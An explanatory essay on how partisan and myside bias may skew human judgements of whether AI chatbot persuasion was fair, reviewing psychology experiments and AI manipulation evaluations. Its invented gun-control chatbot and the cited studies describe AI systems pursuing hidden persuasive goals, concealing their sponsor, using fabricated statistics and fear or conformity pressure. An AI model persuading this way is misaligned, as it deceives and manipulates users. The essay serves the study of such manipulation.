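# Myside and partisan bias in judging whether persuasion was legitimate

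## What is being judged, and what would count as bias?

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate arguments and evidence in a way that favours one's own position. Psychologists call it partisan bias when the favoured side is a political party or an ideology. Experiments on the two typically ask people to rate scientific studies, policies or the behaviour of politicians. The same tendency could also affect judgements of whether someone changed another person's mind fairly. Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation need these judgements, and some come from people who only read the conversation afterwards.

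In an invented case, an advocacy group sets up a chatbot to win support for stricter gun laws, and the chatbot never mentions the group. A user starts out thinking the present laws are about right. Over ten minutes the chatbot cites a figure for firearm deaths, tells him that most gun owners already want tighter rules, and asks how he would feel if the next shooting were at his daughter's school. By the end he favours stricter laws. Another person, the assessor, then reads the transcript and decides whether the chatbot persuaded him fairly. Her answer is a legitimacy judgment, a verdict on the means of persuasion.

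### Four questions about one conversation

An assessor who is asked to judge whether a chatbot used fair means to persuade someone can, without noticing, judge something else instead: whether stricter gun laws are right, whether the chatbot argued well, or whether it changed the person's mind.

A judge who is convinced that stricter laws save lives may be reluctant to call a conversation unfair if it led the user to agree with her. But inventing a statistic is unfair even when it supports a true conclusion, and a scrupulously honest conversation can leave someone believing something false. Fairness is also separate from the strength of the argument, since a weak argument can be presented honestly and a strong one can be accompanied by a threat.

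A single transcript cannot show whether persuasion worked in the technical sense. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss politics with a language model, and measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion afterwards between those people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation. There is no control group for the user in the gun case, whose opinion might have changed anyway. His liking the message would not settle the question either. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that making a message more likable does not necessarily change attitudes. The effect also depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces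 persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message beforehand saying that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%.

The best evidence that a persuader's success doesn't show whether the persuasion was fair is an experiment at Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave a model a hidden goal, such as winning the user over to one side of a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics; in another they let it choose its tactics but told it not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two versions changed minds at about the same rate. Compared with people who only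 read one-sided information cards, the odds that a user switched sides were 2.10 times as high with the first version and 1.83 times as high with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less opinion change.

Some unfair means of persuasion work and others don't. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary of the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive arguments that AI makes tend to be the least accurate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes debates in which an AI that could use fabricated statistics shifted people's stances more than ordinary human arguments did. An assessor can therefore infer very little about how a chatbot behaved from the fact that the user changed his mind.

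Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the process of persuasion from its outcome, and a legitimacy judgment concerns the process. On their account, rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to reflect on them, while manipulation bypasses his capacity to reason. Manipulation wrongs him as a process even if it fails, but it leads to a harmful outcome only if it succeeds and leaves him worse off. Some laws do depend on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

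### Grounds for calling the means unfair

Akbulut and colleagues list eight manipulative tactics, including false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and appeals to fear and guilt. Outright falsehood and a concealed purpose belong on the list too. An assessor can check some of these much more fully than others without first deciding who is right about guns.

| Ground | Example from a conversation on gun control | What the assessor needs to know |
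|---|---|---|
| False claim | A wrong figure for firearm deaths | The official count |
| Concealed purpose | No mention of the advocacy group | The instructions the group gave the chatbot |
| False urgency | "The vote is tomorrow" | The date of the vote |
| Pressure to conform | "Most gun owners already want this" | A survey for the claim; a judgment for the pressure |
| Appeal to fear | The question about the daughter's school | Whether the chatbot exaggerated the danger |
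| Unfair blame | "Gun owners have blood on their hands" | Whether they deserve the blame |

A supporter and an opponent of gun control should get the same answer when they look up a death count or a date, although their politics may affect whether they think the count should include suicides. Whether a purpose was concealed can also be checked neutrally, but the transcript alone will rarely reveal it, so the assessor must see the operator's instructions to the model. Concealment matters partly because people respond differently once they know the purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The experiment also measured perceived manipulation and the acceptability of the campaign separately from the change in attitude.

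To judge the last two rows, the assessor needs something like her own position on the issue, which was a distraction in the earlier rows. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as stirring up excessive negative emotion by "exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones", and unfair blame as blame without sufficient justification. To apply the word "exaggerating" to the school question, the assessor needs a view on how much danger guns pose to schoolchildren and how much the law could reduce it, and that is most of what the two sides disagree about.

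The same project shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Akbulut and colleagues had people label replies that an automated rater had already flagged as manipulative, many of them borderline. Experts and lay readers agreed no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.046. The experts labelled only a small number of replies, and readers can disagree about what counts as fearmongering for reasons unrelated to politics. Still, when the definition settles so little, people have to rely on something else to reach a verdict.

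### Why ask an outsider at all?

The user was present for the conversation and his mind changed, and researchers do ask users about this directly. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of whether lessons about AI affect how people respond to persuasion, had participants rate the statement that their decision was "based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence". It also asked whether the agent had presented important information, including possible downsides.

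But the persuasion may have shaped the user's answer. If the chatbot invented the figure and he believed it, he will sincerely report that he weighed the evidence. If the chatbot is his main source on the subject, he has no way of noticing what it left out.

The DeepMind experiment suggests that users may notice little when a chatbot argues for one side or manipulates them. Every model in it was instructed to argue for one side, yet users in the policy conversations gave an average rating of 3.70 out of 5 to the statement that the chatbot gave them "a balanced and objective perspective". When the model was also instructed to manipulate, it produced more than three times as many manipulative replies, but that rating fell only to 3.50, and its helpfulness rating barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.24.

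Less direct evidence from everyday use points the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. An automated classifier picked out those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these a thumbs up more often than average, including when the conversation showed signs that the AI had led them to adopt a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways at odds with their own values, and in many of these conversations they expressed regret.

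I would be cautious about applying this to politics, since the beliefs were often about conspiracies or a romantic interest's hidden feelings, and only some users rate their conversations. The contrast is still informative, because a person who sends an AI-written message may see it go wrong, while a person who has adopted a false belief usually gets no such warning. His approval is therefore least reliable as a test when a test matters most.

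Outside judges are used because they have not been through the persuasion themselves, but they still have their own opinions. According to *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), surveys in 2022 suggested that roughly half of Americans wanted stricter gun laws, while the other half thought the laws were about right or too strict. Almost anyone who reads the gun-control transcript will already have taken a side on the issue.

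### Bias as a difference between two verdicts

A transcript's direction is the side the persuader argues for. The transcript is congruent for an assessor who holds that side and incongruent for one who opposes it. The congruence gap is the average rating of congruent transcripts minus the average rating of incongruent ones. If a group of assessors rates congruent transcripts 5.1 on a seven-point fairness scale and incongruent ones 4.3, the gap is 0.8. Myside bias would produce a positive gap, but so would several other things, which researchers have to rule out before attributing the gap to bias.

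The standard tool for this is the matched-information design, in which people evaluate material that is identical except for the side it favours. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of such experiments on American liberals and conservatives, describes two classic examples. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty fictitious studies of whether it deters murder, varying the results but not the methods. Both groups thought the research was better when the results agreed with them. In 2003 Cohen gave Democrats and Republicans identical welfare policies and varied only which party in Congress was said to back them. Both groups liked a policy more when their own party was said to back it. Lord's participants showed myside bias in the broad sense by favouring their own view on an issue, while Cohen's favoured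 their own party, since nothing in the policy itself had changed.

The reasoning relies on a principle that rational choice theorists call invariance, which says that a judgment should not change when only something irrelevant to it has changed. If people choose differently between the same two medical programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost, something other than the programmes is affecting their choice. The same principle applies to judgments of fairness. Suppose a second chatbot argues for looser gun laws. It cites a figure for gun use in self-defence, says that most gun owners want fewer rules, and asks the user how he would feel if an intruder broke in and he had no weapon. If the two chatbots really used the same means and the assessor condemns only one of them, the remaining explanation is the side each chatbot argued for.

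The condition that both sides really used the same means is hard to meet. The intruder and the school shooting may not be equally frightening or equally likely. Ditto and colleagues left out studies whose persuasive essays for the two sides differed substantially in content, because a reader might prefer one essay for its merits. They also required participants to rate the material itself, which ruled out studies that only measured general attitudes afterwards. Someone who ends up more in favour of the death penalty after reading a study may simply have learned from it, but it is harder to excuse marking down the study's method because of its result. Even then, they admit, it is difficult to rule out that participants had prior reasons to trust one result over the other.

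Without matching, a lopsided verdict doesn't establish bias. Suppose an assessor who wants stricter laws reads two real conversations and rates the chatbot on her side 6 out of 7 for fairness and the opposing chatbot 3. She may have judged the opposing chatbot more harshly, or it may have behaved worse. Present systems can differ in this way. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, warns that the information chatbots give is not always accurate, "especially when it supports right-wing positions". If so, an even-handed assessor would rate right-wing persuasion lower on average, and a conservative who saw no difference would be overlooking the inaccuracies.

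Equal scores don't prove that an assessor is unbiased. If the chatbot on her own side told worse lies and she still gave both conversations the same score, her bias has hidden a real difference between them. Asking partisans which side is being unfair doesn't help either. When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website, Democrats saw the average Republican as substantially more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans believed the reverse. To tell whether a low score reflects a harsh assessor or a badly behaved persuader, researchers need assessors from both sides and transcripts that argue for each side.

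## Do people rate arguments for their own side as better?

On average, people rate arguments for their own side as moderately better. Psychologists tested this by asking people to rate the strength of arguments and evidence, rather than the fairness of persuasion. Still, an assessor who can't put her politics aside when judging a statistic may have the same trouble when judging how a chatbot used it.

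The best-known experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper's on the death penalty, although it had only 48 participants, 24 on each side. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, report that everyone read one study for each side, with criticisms of both and replies to the criticisms, and that the two groups disagreed more afterwards than before. They point out that this follows from each group favouring the study that agreed with it. A reader who accepts the study on her side and dismisses the other thinks she has a new reason for her view.

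### Looking harder for flaws

Edwards and Smith proposed that any argument automatically brings to mind some of what the reader already believes about the subject. She rates an argument that agrees with those beliefs without much further thought, but if it conflicts with them, she deliberately searches her memory for reasons against it, and whatever she finds lowers her rating. They call this a disconfirmation bias.

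To test the idea, they asked 112 Michigan undergraduates for their opinions on 45 statements. They then picked seven issues, including the death penalty, parental consent for abortion and adoption by gay couples, on which the students divided about evenly and the two sides claimed similar knowledge. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 very short arguments, one for each side of each issue. The argument against the death penalty was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, and the argument for it was that an executed person will never commit another crime. The researchers told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, whatever they thought of the conclusion.

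On five of the seven issues, students with a firm position rated the opposing argument roughly half as high as the argument for their own side. The two sets of arguments were well matched, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.57 out of 7 across all students. Students also spent longer reading the opposing arguments on those five issues. When they listed their thoughts afterwards, they raised more objections to conclusions they rejected, some of which repeated the same objection in different words. One student, answering the claim that gay couples should not adopt, wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support.

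Edwards and Smith argue against a simpler explanation, that each side knows more facts in its own favour and draws on them whichever argument it reads. If that were so, they argue, students would have listed as many thoughts about conclusions they liked as about conclusions they disliked. On most of the issues, students listed fewer thoughts about the conclusions they liked.

The two exceptions were the death sentence for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Students said they knew less about these issues than about the others, and they had fairly weak feelings about them. A second experiment tried to separate knowledge from feeling. Edwards and Smith chose 85 Brown University students who had scored near the average on a test of facts about the death penalty, and gave them the argument about innocent people. Supporters of the death penalty rated it much lower than opponents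 did. Supporters with strong feelings rated it lowest, although their position was no more extreme than that of calmer supporters. The statistical evidence for this extra effect of emotion was borderline.

Suppose an opponent of stricter gun laws assesses the invented chatbot conversation from earlier. On this account, she will ask whether the figure for firearm deaths includes suicides and which survey found that most gun owners want tighter rules. The faults she reports may all be real, and a supporter could miss all of them in the same transcript. The supporter's more lenient verdict may therefore be the more biased one.

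### Arguments with the same logic

Edwards and Smith's arguments scored equally well on average, but they still raised different considerations, such as a fear of executing the innocent and a wish to stop murderers from killing again. Čavojová and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion and whose validity depends only on their form. In an invented example, "Everything that ends a human life is wrong; abortion ends a human life; so abortion is wrong" has the same form as "Everything that protects women's health is right; abortion protects women's health; so abortion is right." Both are valid, and a reader can admit that while rejecting one of the premises.

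Jarrett summarised the study for the British Psychological Society in *"My side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic*. The 387 participants, mostly university students in Slovakia and Poland, had trouble accepting valid syllogisms that contradicted their views on abortion and rejecting invalid ones that agreed with those views. The effect was modest and seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes. Students who had studied logic were more biased than the rest, though one sample is too little evidence to conclude that the logic lessons caused this.

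Čavojová's materials were matched as closely as possible, but it is less clear that people misjudge syllogisms for the same reason they mark down ordinary arguments. Edwards and Smith note that, according to most theories of deductive reasoning, people who can't work out whether a syllogism is valid fall back on whether its conclusion sounds true. A conversation about gun laws is much easier to follow than a syllogism, so an assessor has less need of that shortcut.

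### Does a good argument still beat a bad one?

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which Deans-Browne and Singmann tested whether people rate arguments only by whether they agree with them, or also by their quality. American participants stated their beliefs on eight political topics and rated an argument on each. The good arguments offered strong evidence, such as a comparison of the rate of gun homicide in the United States with the average of 22 other high-income countries. The bad ones restated their own conclusion or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

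People rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but in the first experiment, the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed and disagreed with was roughly three times as large. Deans-Browne and Singmann worried that asking for people's beliefs first had suggested that those beliefs should affect the ratings, so in the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same.

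Some of the bad arguments in the third experiment were inconsistent, giving evidence for the conclusion at the beginning and end and evidence against it in the middle. For each topic, the left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants preferred the left-wing version, and right-leaning participants preferred the right-wing one.

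In a related experiment, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Ratings also rose with belief, by about a third of a point for each step on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true", or 1.95 points across the whole scale.

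These averages imply that a person at the very end of the belief scale would rate an appeal to authority for her own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. Someone only one step from the middle would still rate the good opposing argument about 0.8 points higher. Agreement therefore outweighs quality mainly among people with firm views, and many people have firm views on gun control or abortion.

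The claim that belief matters three times as much as quality depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments. In the experiment with 152 people, which compared good arguments with appeals to authority, the effect of belief was about a third larger than the effect of quality. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared good arguments with inconsistent ones in a sample of 112. Belief made a difference of up to 1.2 points, and quality made a difference of 0.68. Belief had the larger effect each time, but all these participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and the experiments used similar materials.

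In both of the smaller experiments, agreement raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. This doesn't fit well with Edwards and Smith's account, in which people examine opposing arguments closely and accept friendly ones with little scrutiny. If so, they should notice poor quality mainly in opposing arguments, and their ratings of good and bad arguments should differ less on their own side. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues used a surprise memory test to check another possible mechanism. They reasoned that an agreeable argument might remind readers of other supporting facts, which they then credit to the argument. If so, people should have falsely remembered reading agreeable sentences that weren't there. Beliefs had no consistent effect of this kind on memory, so the bias in ratings is still much better established than any explanation of it.

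### The average over 51 experiments

Ditto and colleagues gathered the American evidence by searching for published and unpublished work up to December 2016. They found more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations, of which 48 articles met their conditions. Each experiment had to use matched material, have people rate it directly, include Americans from both sides, and record where they stood on a left-right measure. The requirement for matched material excluded a well-known experiment by Taber and Lodge (2006), which also found that people's prior views affected how they rated political arguments. Ditto and colleagues could not get the data they needed for ten of the 48 articles, which left 38 articles covering 51 studies and 18,815 participants.

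The average correlation between whether material favoured a participant's side and how highly the participant rated it was r = .245. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias, and 1 would mean that the rating depended entirely on whether the material favoured the participant's side. The table converts the main results into a gap on a seven-point scale. It also gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating of congruent (favourable) material is higher than a randomly chosen rating of incongruent material, which would be 50% without bias. The conversion is approximate and assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that half of them concern congruent material.

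| Studies | r | Gap in points out of 7 | Chance that the congruent rating is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | .245 | 0.8 | 64% |
| Liberals only | .235 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Conservatives only | .255 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 42 published | .266 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 9 unpublished | .139 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Lord, Ross and Lepper | .643 | 2.5 | 88% |

A gap of 0.8 is hard to notice in one person's ratings, because people differ by more than that for many reasons. It could still change whether a conversation passes when many ratings are close to the pass mark.

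The famous experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper found a much larger effect than is typical. The other five studies of capital punishment in the collection have correlations between .076 and .290. Lord and colleagues used a small sample and chose people with strong views, both of which could help explain the difference.

Individual results also vary widely. Twelve of the 51 studies found no statistically significant bias. One of them, on outsourcing, had 161 participants and a correlation of .001. The three studies of gun control found correlations from .012 to .366. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from almost zero to r = .486, or about 1.7 points on the same seven-point scale. They looked for study features that might explain the variation and found none, although some of the groups they compared contained only three or four studies.

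The correlation was nearly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to print striking results. However, a standard check for missing small studies with weak effects found no sign of them, and the unpublished studies still showed some bias. Since there were only nine unpublished studies, the safest reading is that the bias exists and that .245 may be somewhat too high.

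In 35 of the 51 studies, people rated something other than arguments or evidence, such as a policy or a politician's behaviour. The other 16 used scientific evidence and had an average correlation of .268, slightly higher than in the 35, so the overall figure is a reasonable guide to how people judge evidence.

### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Ditto and colleagues found almost the same amount of bias in liberals and conservatives. The average difference within studies was .009, which could easily have been due to chance. Baron and Jost (2019) rejected this conclusion in *False Equivalence*, arguing that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between the two sides. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate bias in general will look for an issue on which both sides care equally, such as the death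 penalty. If conservatives are more biased over politics as a whole, a collection of such issues would not show it. Baron and Jost also denied that this pattern of ratings is irrational.

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues reply that very few of the researchers were comparing the two sides. Most had not reported separate results for liberals and conservatives, so they had little reason to make the two sides come out equal. Psychologists are also mostly liberal, and might just as easily have drifted towards topics on which conservatives look bad. They add that a fair comparison must give both sides an equal motive to be biased, and that equal motives need not lead to equal bias. For example, Republicans might have followed their party's endorsement of a policy while Democrats judged the policy on its content.

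That answers the suggestion of a rigged comparison better than it answers the complaint about topics. Ditto and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that their topics represent politics as a whole, and they doubt that anyone could define a representative set. They can point to variety, since the studies also cover abortion, health care, immigration, global warming and taxes. They found equality across these topics, but only for Americans and in one kind of task.

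Baron and Jost also argue that liberals in the United States currently have better habits of reasoning. Ditto and colleagues interpret part of this argument as relying on the accuracy of liberal beliefs, and reply that accuracy and bias are different things. Two people can treat all information with equal care, yet one can end up with less accurate beliefs because they follow a less reliable news source.

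Even if the two sides are equally biased over politics as a whole, they may not be on a given issue. In one of the three gun-control studies, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, the correlation was .352 for conservatives and .072 for liberals. In another, by MacCoun and Paletz, both liberals and conservatives rated the liberal-friendly findings higher. To know how supporters and opponents of gun control will judge a particular set of transcripts, researchers have to measure both groups on those transcripts.

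### Who is most biased?

Choosing more intelligent assessors is unlikely to help. Stanovich and West's 2007 study was titled *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability*, and their 2013 review with Toplak reached much the same conclusion. *Myside bias A Psychology Concept* (2025), a short introduction, also says that intelligence does not strongly predict the bias. Education seems to offer little protection either. Hedrih reports that Deans-Browne and Singmann's second sample was markedly less educated than their first, but the results were the same.

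Some evidence suggests that greater cognitive sophistication can encourage partisan bias. In their reply to Baron and Jost, Ditto and colleagues cite as evidence for this work by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, who showed people tables of outcomes from which a careful reader could calculate the right answer. One plausible reason is that skilled readers are better at finding the flaw in an unwelcome result, but have no more motive than anyone else to look for one in a welcome result.

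How strongly people feel about an issue predicts their bias better than their intelligence does. In Edwards and Smith's experiment, students who felt strongly about the death penalty marked the opposing argument down most, and there was no detectable bias on issues that students knew and cared less about. Even among students with middling views, ratings leaned towards the student's own side on all 14 arguments, although few of those correlations were statistically significant on their own. In the experiments by Deans-Browne and colleagues, ratings also shifted steadily with every step along the belief scale. A researcher who recruits assessors will therefore learn more about their likely bias by asking what they think of gun control, and how strongly, than by giving them an intelligence test.

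## Do people judge the same method of influence as fairer when it serves their side?

In most experiments, people rated a method of influence as fairer when it served their own side. These ratings are closer to judgments of legitimacy than ratings of argument strength are, because they concern the method itself. But participants judged government policies, campaign attacks and changes to election rules, not conversations.

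### Nudges for liberal and conservative purposes

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any options or changing their costs much. For example, an employer might enrol all staff in a pension unless they opt out. Some people object that nudges are manipulative because those affected often don't notice them. Who makes this objection seems to depend on which party is in power. When David Cameron's relatively conservative government began using nudges in Britain, the complaints came mostly from the left. When Barack Obama's government did the same in the United States, a commentator on Fox News called it "propaganda and mind control".

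Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, suspected that people who thought they were judging a method were really judging its purpose. In their first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as automatic enrolment, asking people to make a public commitment, and telling them how others behave. The researchers followed each description with a randomly assigned example of its use. One participant might read that telling people what others do could increase food stamp claims among poor people, while another might read that it could increase claims for a capital gains tax break among wealthy people. The other political examples were school programmes on safe sex and on intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer.

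Participants then rated the nudge "as a general approach to public policy", with instructions to put the example aside. On five-point scales, they rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers. For all five nudges, both liberals and conservatives gave higher ratings when the example served their own side's goal.

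Three more experiments, all on automatic enrolment, had results in the same direction. The gaps in the table are estimated differences, in standard deviations, between ratings of a nudge on the participant's own side and ratings of one on the other side.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Gap for "very liberal" people | Gap for "very conservative" people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
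| 462 adults | The goal: food stamps or safe sex, against tax breaks or intelligent design | 0.62 | 0.26 | below .001 |
| 355 adults | The administration: Obama or Bush | 0.51 | 0.60 | .05 |
| 107 senior officials | The goal: food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | .017 (one-tailed) |
| 48 mayors | The goal: safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | .079 (one-tailed) |

These estimates are for people at the two ends of a seven-point political scale, and moderates showed much less bias. In the first experiment, the two ends average 0.44, close to the half standard deviation implied by Ditto and colleagues' average for political material in general.

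The figures in the first row can't establish that liberals are more biased than conservatives, even though liberals look more than twice as biased. The statistical model fitted a single straight line across the political scale, and on that line even moderates slightly preferred nudges with liberal examples. The same imbalance would appear if people in general liked food stamps and sex education more than tax breaks and intelligent design.

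A more charitable reading of the first experiment is that participants who learned that officials could use automatic enrolment to give tax breaks to the rich took the example as a clue to how officials would use it next. The second experiment made this less likely by keeping the goal the same. Participants read about a real 2006 law that encouraged companies to enrol employees in retirement savings plans automatically. Both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced it, but the researchers named only one of them to each participant. Liberals found automatic enrolment less acceptable under Bush, and conservatives found it less acceptable under Obama. Participants who distrusted a president might still have worried about what else he would do with the method.

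On its own, that result is weak. It was borderline statistically significant (p = .05) only after the researchers excluded 73 people who already knew of the law, and including them raises the p-value to .12. The president's name had no reliable effect on those 73, perhaps because they already had an opinion of the policy.

Experience in government evidently doesn't remove the bias. The third experiment recruited senior officials from a course at Harvard, three-quarters of whom said they could directly affect public policy, and the fourth recruited mayors at a conference. The estimated gaps in both groups were larger than the public's, but the samples were small, and the one-tailed p-values count only results in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would roughly double them, leaving the officials' result significant and the mayors' well short of significance. These experiments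 therefore can't show that government experience makes the bias worse.

The first two experiments also included versions without a partisan cue, in which participants read about a nudge with a generic example or read that "lawmakers" had enforced the pensions law. In these versions, political leaning had almost no relation to the ratings, with correlations of .00 in the first experiment and −.06 in the second. Liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about the methods only when they knew whose purpose a method served. Researchers could try hiding the side in transcripts too, but a chatbot that argues for stricter gun laws reveals its side in almost every reply.

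Some people objected to nudges on principle. When no example was given, participants with more libertarian views rated all the nudges lower (a correlation of −.22). With an example, that correlation shrank to −.10, while participants' ratings of a nudge correlated .30 with their opinions of its goal. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people replace a hard question, whether the method is acceptable, with an easier one, whether they like the goal. Participants gave their opinions of the goals last, so rating the nudges could have influenced those opinions. That influence can't explain the main result, which rests on the random pairing of nudges and goals.

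The combined rating mixes approval with ethics, which makes it a less precise measure of how people judge persuasion. Two of the six questions asked about support and opposition, as did two of the four that the mayors answered. The answers were strongly correlated, so participants who withheld support usually also called the nudge manipulative or coercive. But the gaps in the table are for the combined rating, and the gap for "manipulative" alone could be smaller.

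### Campaign attacks in principle and in practice

People may also have a rule about fair persuasion but apply it only when it suits them. In *Fair's Fair?*, Stevens and colleagues (2013) measured people's rules separately from their judgements. They ran national telephone surveys in 2002, 2004 and 2008, with more than 2,000 interviews in all. Interviewers first asked Americans whether it is fair for a candidate to criticise an opponent on various grounds, such as saying one thing and voting another, or taking money from special interests.

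The interviewers then asked about 31 criticisms that presidential candidates and their supporters had made in the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns. One accused John Kerry, the Democratic candidate in 2004, of preaching fiscal responsibility after voting for the largest tax increase in American history. The interviewers didn't say that these were examples of the general grounds. Anyone who noticed the connection would probably have tried to be consistent, which would have made bias harder to find.

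The researchers compared four accounts of how a person's rule and her party combine to produce a verdict.

| Account | Does the rule affect the verdict? | Whose verdicts does party affect? | Criticisms it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partisan bias | Yes | Nobody's | 0 |
| Weak partisan bias | Yes | Only people who think such attacks are fair in principle | 0 |
| Strong partisan bias | Yes | People on both sides of the rule | 27 |
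| Only partisan bias | No | People on both sides of the rule | 4 |

To choose between the accounts, Stevens and colleagues simulated the estimates for each criticism 100,000 times and counted how often the directions of the effects matched each account. "Strong" therefore describes how widely party affects people, and even a small effect could be labeled strong. The effects were often large, however. For the charge of saying one thing and voting another, people were 10 to 60 percentage points more likely to call the criticism fair if its target belonged to the other party. For special-interest money, the gap was about 10 to 50 points.

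Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on which grounds for attack were fair, and wherever they clearly differed, Republicans were more permissive. Yet Republicans were less willing than Democrats to accept the real attacks on George W. Bush and John McCain, and more willing to accept those on Al Gore, Kerry and Obama. Different rules about what is fair can't explain this pattern.

People who thought a kind of attack was unfair in principle were still usually less likely to accept a real example of it. They applied a principle most consistently when almost everyone agreed on it. For example, only 3% thought it fair to criticise a candidate for the behaviour of family members, and about 10% accepted specific attacks of this kind on Bush and Gore. Party seemed to affect verdicts even here, although the weak account fitted verdicts on the Gore attack about as well as the strong one.

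A partisan may call an attack on her candidate unfair because she believes it is false. In 2004, Stevens and colleagues tested this with the claim that Kerry had not deserved his three Purple Hearts, the medals that American soldiers receive for combat wounds. Swift Boat Veterans for Truth had made similar accusations during the campaign. Half the sample heard only the attack. Among people with the same view on whether attacks on military records are acceptable in principle, Republicans were 40 to 50 percentage points more likely than Democrats to call it fair. The other half also heard that an independent organisation had questioned the attack's accuracy. This information reduced the gap by more than half among people who rejected such attacks in principle, but the gap shrank less among those who accepted them.

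Much of the original gap may therefore have been a disagreement about the facts. Two people can agree that an accusation is fair if it is true, and still disagree about whether this attack was fair because they believe different things about Kerry's war record. The correction also made everyone less likely to call the attack fair, which left less room for the parties to differ. In the gun-control conversation, a checked figure for firearm deaths could narrow the gap over the statistic in the same way, but not the gap over the question about the daughter's school.

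### Breaking democratic norms

Teas (2025), in *Partisan or Principled?*, ran two experiments with 2,352 participants to study whether people excuse breaches of democratic norms that help their own party. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first, 980 people read invented news stories about three breaches: officials drastically cutting the time allowed for voting by post, a governor ignoring warnings about hacked voting machines, and a governor vetoing a popular bill passed by the opposing party. Depending on the version, the breach helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no stated effect on either party. Both Democrats and Republicans objected less when their own party gained.

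In this experiment, Republicans' opposition to a breach fell more sharply than Democrats' when the breach helped their own party. Republicans also objected less to the limits on postal voting even when their party gained nothing, which suggests they had an opinion about postal voting itself.

In the second experiment, 1,372 people each read a single story. In one, a governor cut election funding, which closed polling places in some areas. In the other, a president labelled a domestic political group a terrorist organisation, which barred its members from running for office. This time, Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically. Teas concludes that postal voting was a special case because politicians had spent years fighting over it. That is plausible, but the second experiment changed both the stories and how many each person read, so the topic may not be the whole explanation.

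The first experiment also asked people how "fair" and how "democratic" the breaches were. According to Petrova, Republicans rated breaches that helped their party as fair, but not as more democratic. They seem to have used "fair" to mean acceptable in a rough contest. An assessor asked whether a chatbot was fair could take the word the same way, and a narrower question about deception or pressure might leave less room for interpretation. The finding comes from one party in one experiment, so it would be worth comparing wordings before choosing one.

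The results of comparing the parties can also depend on when researchers survey them. PsyPost's *Americans more tolerant of anti democratic actions* describes two surveys of support for sixteen ways of eroding democratic norms. About a quarter of the change in attitudes between the surveys was related to whether people's own party held the presidency. Democrats and Republicans had similar average support, but a survey under only one president could have made one party look less principled.

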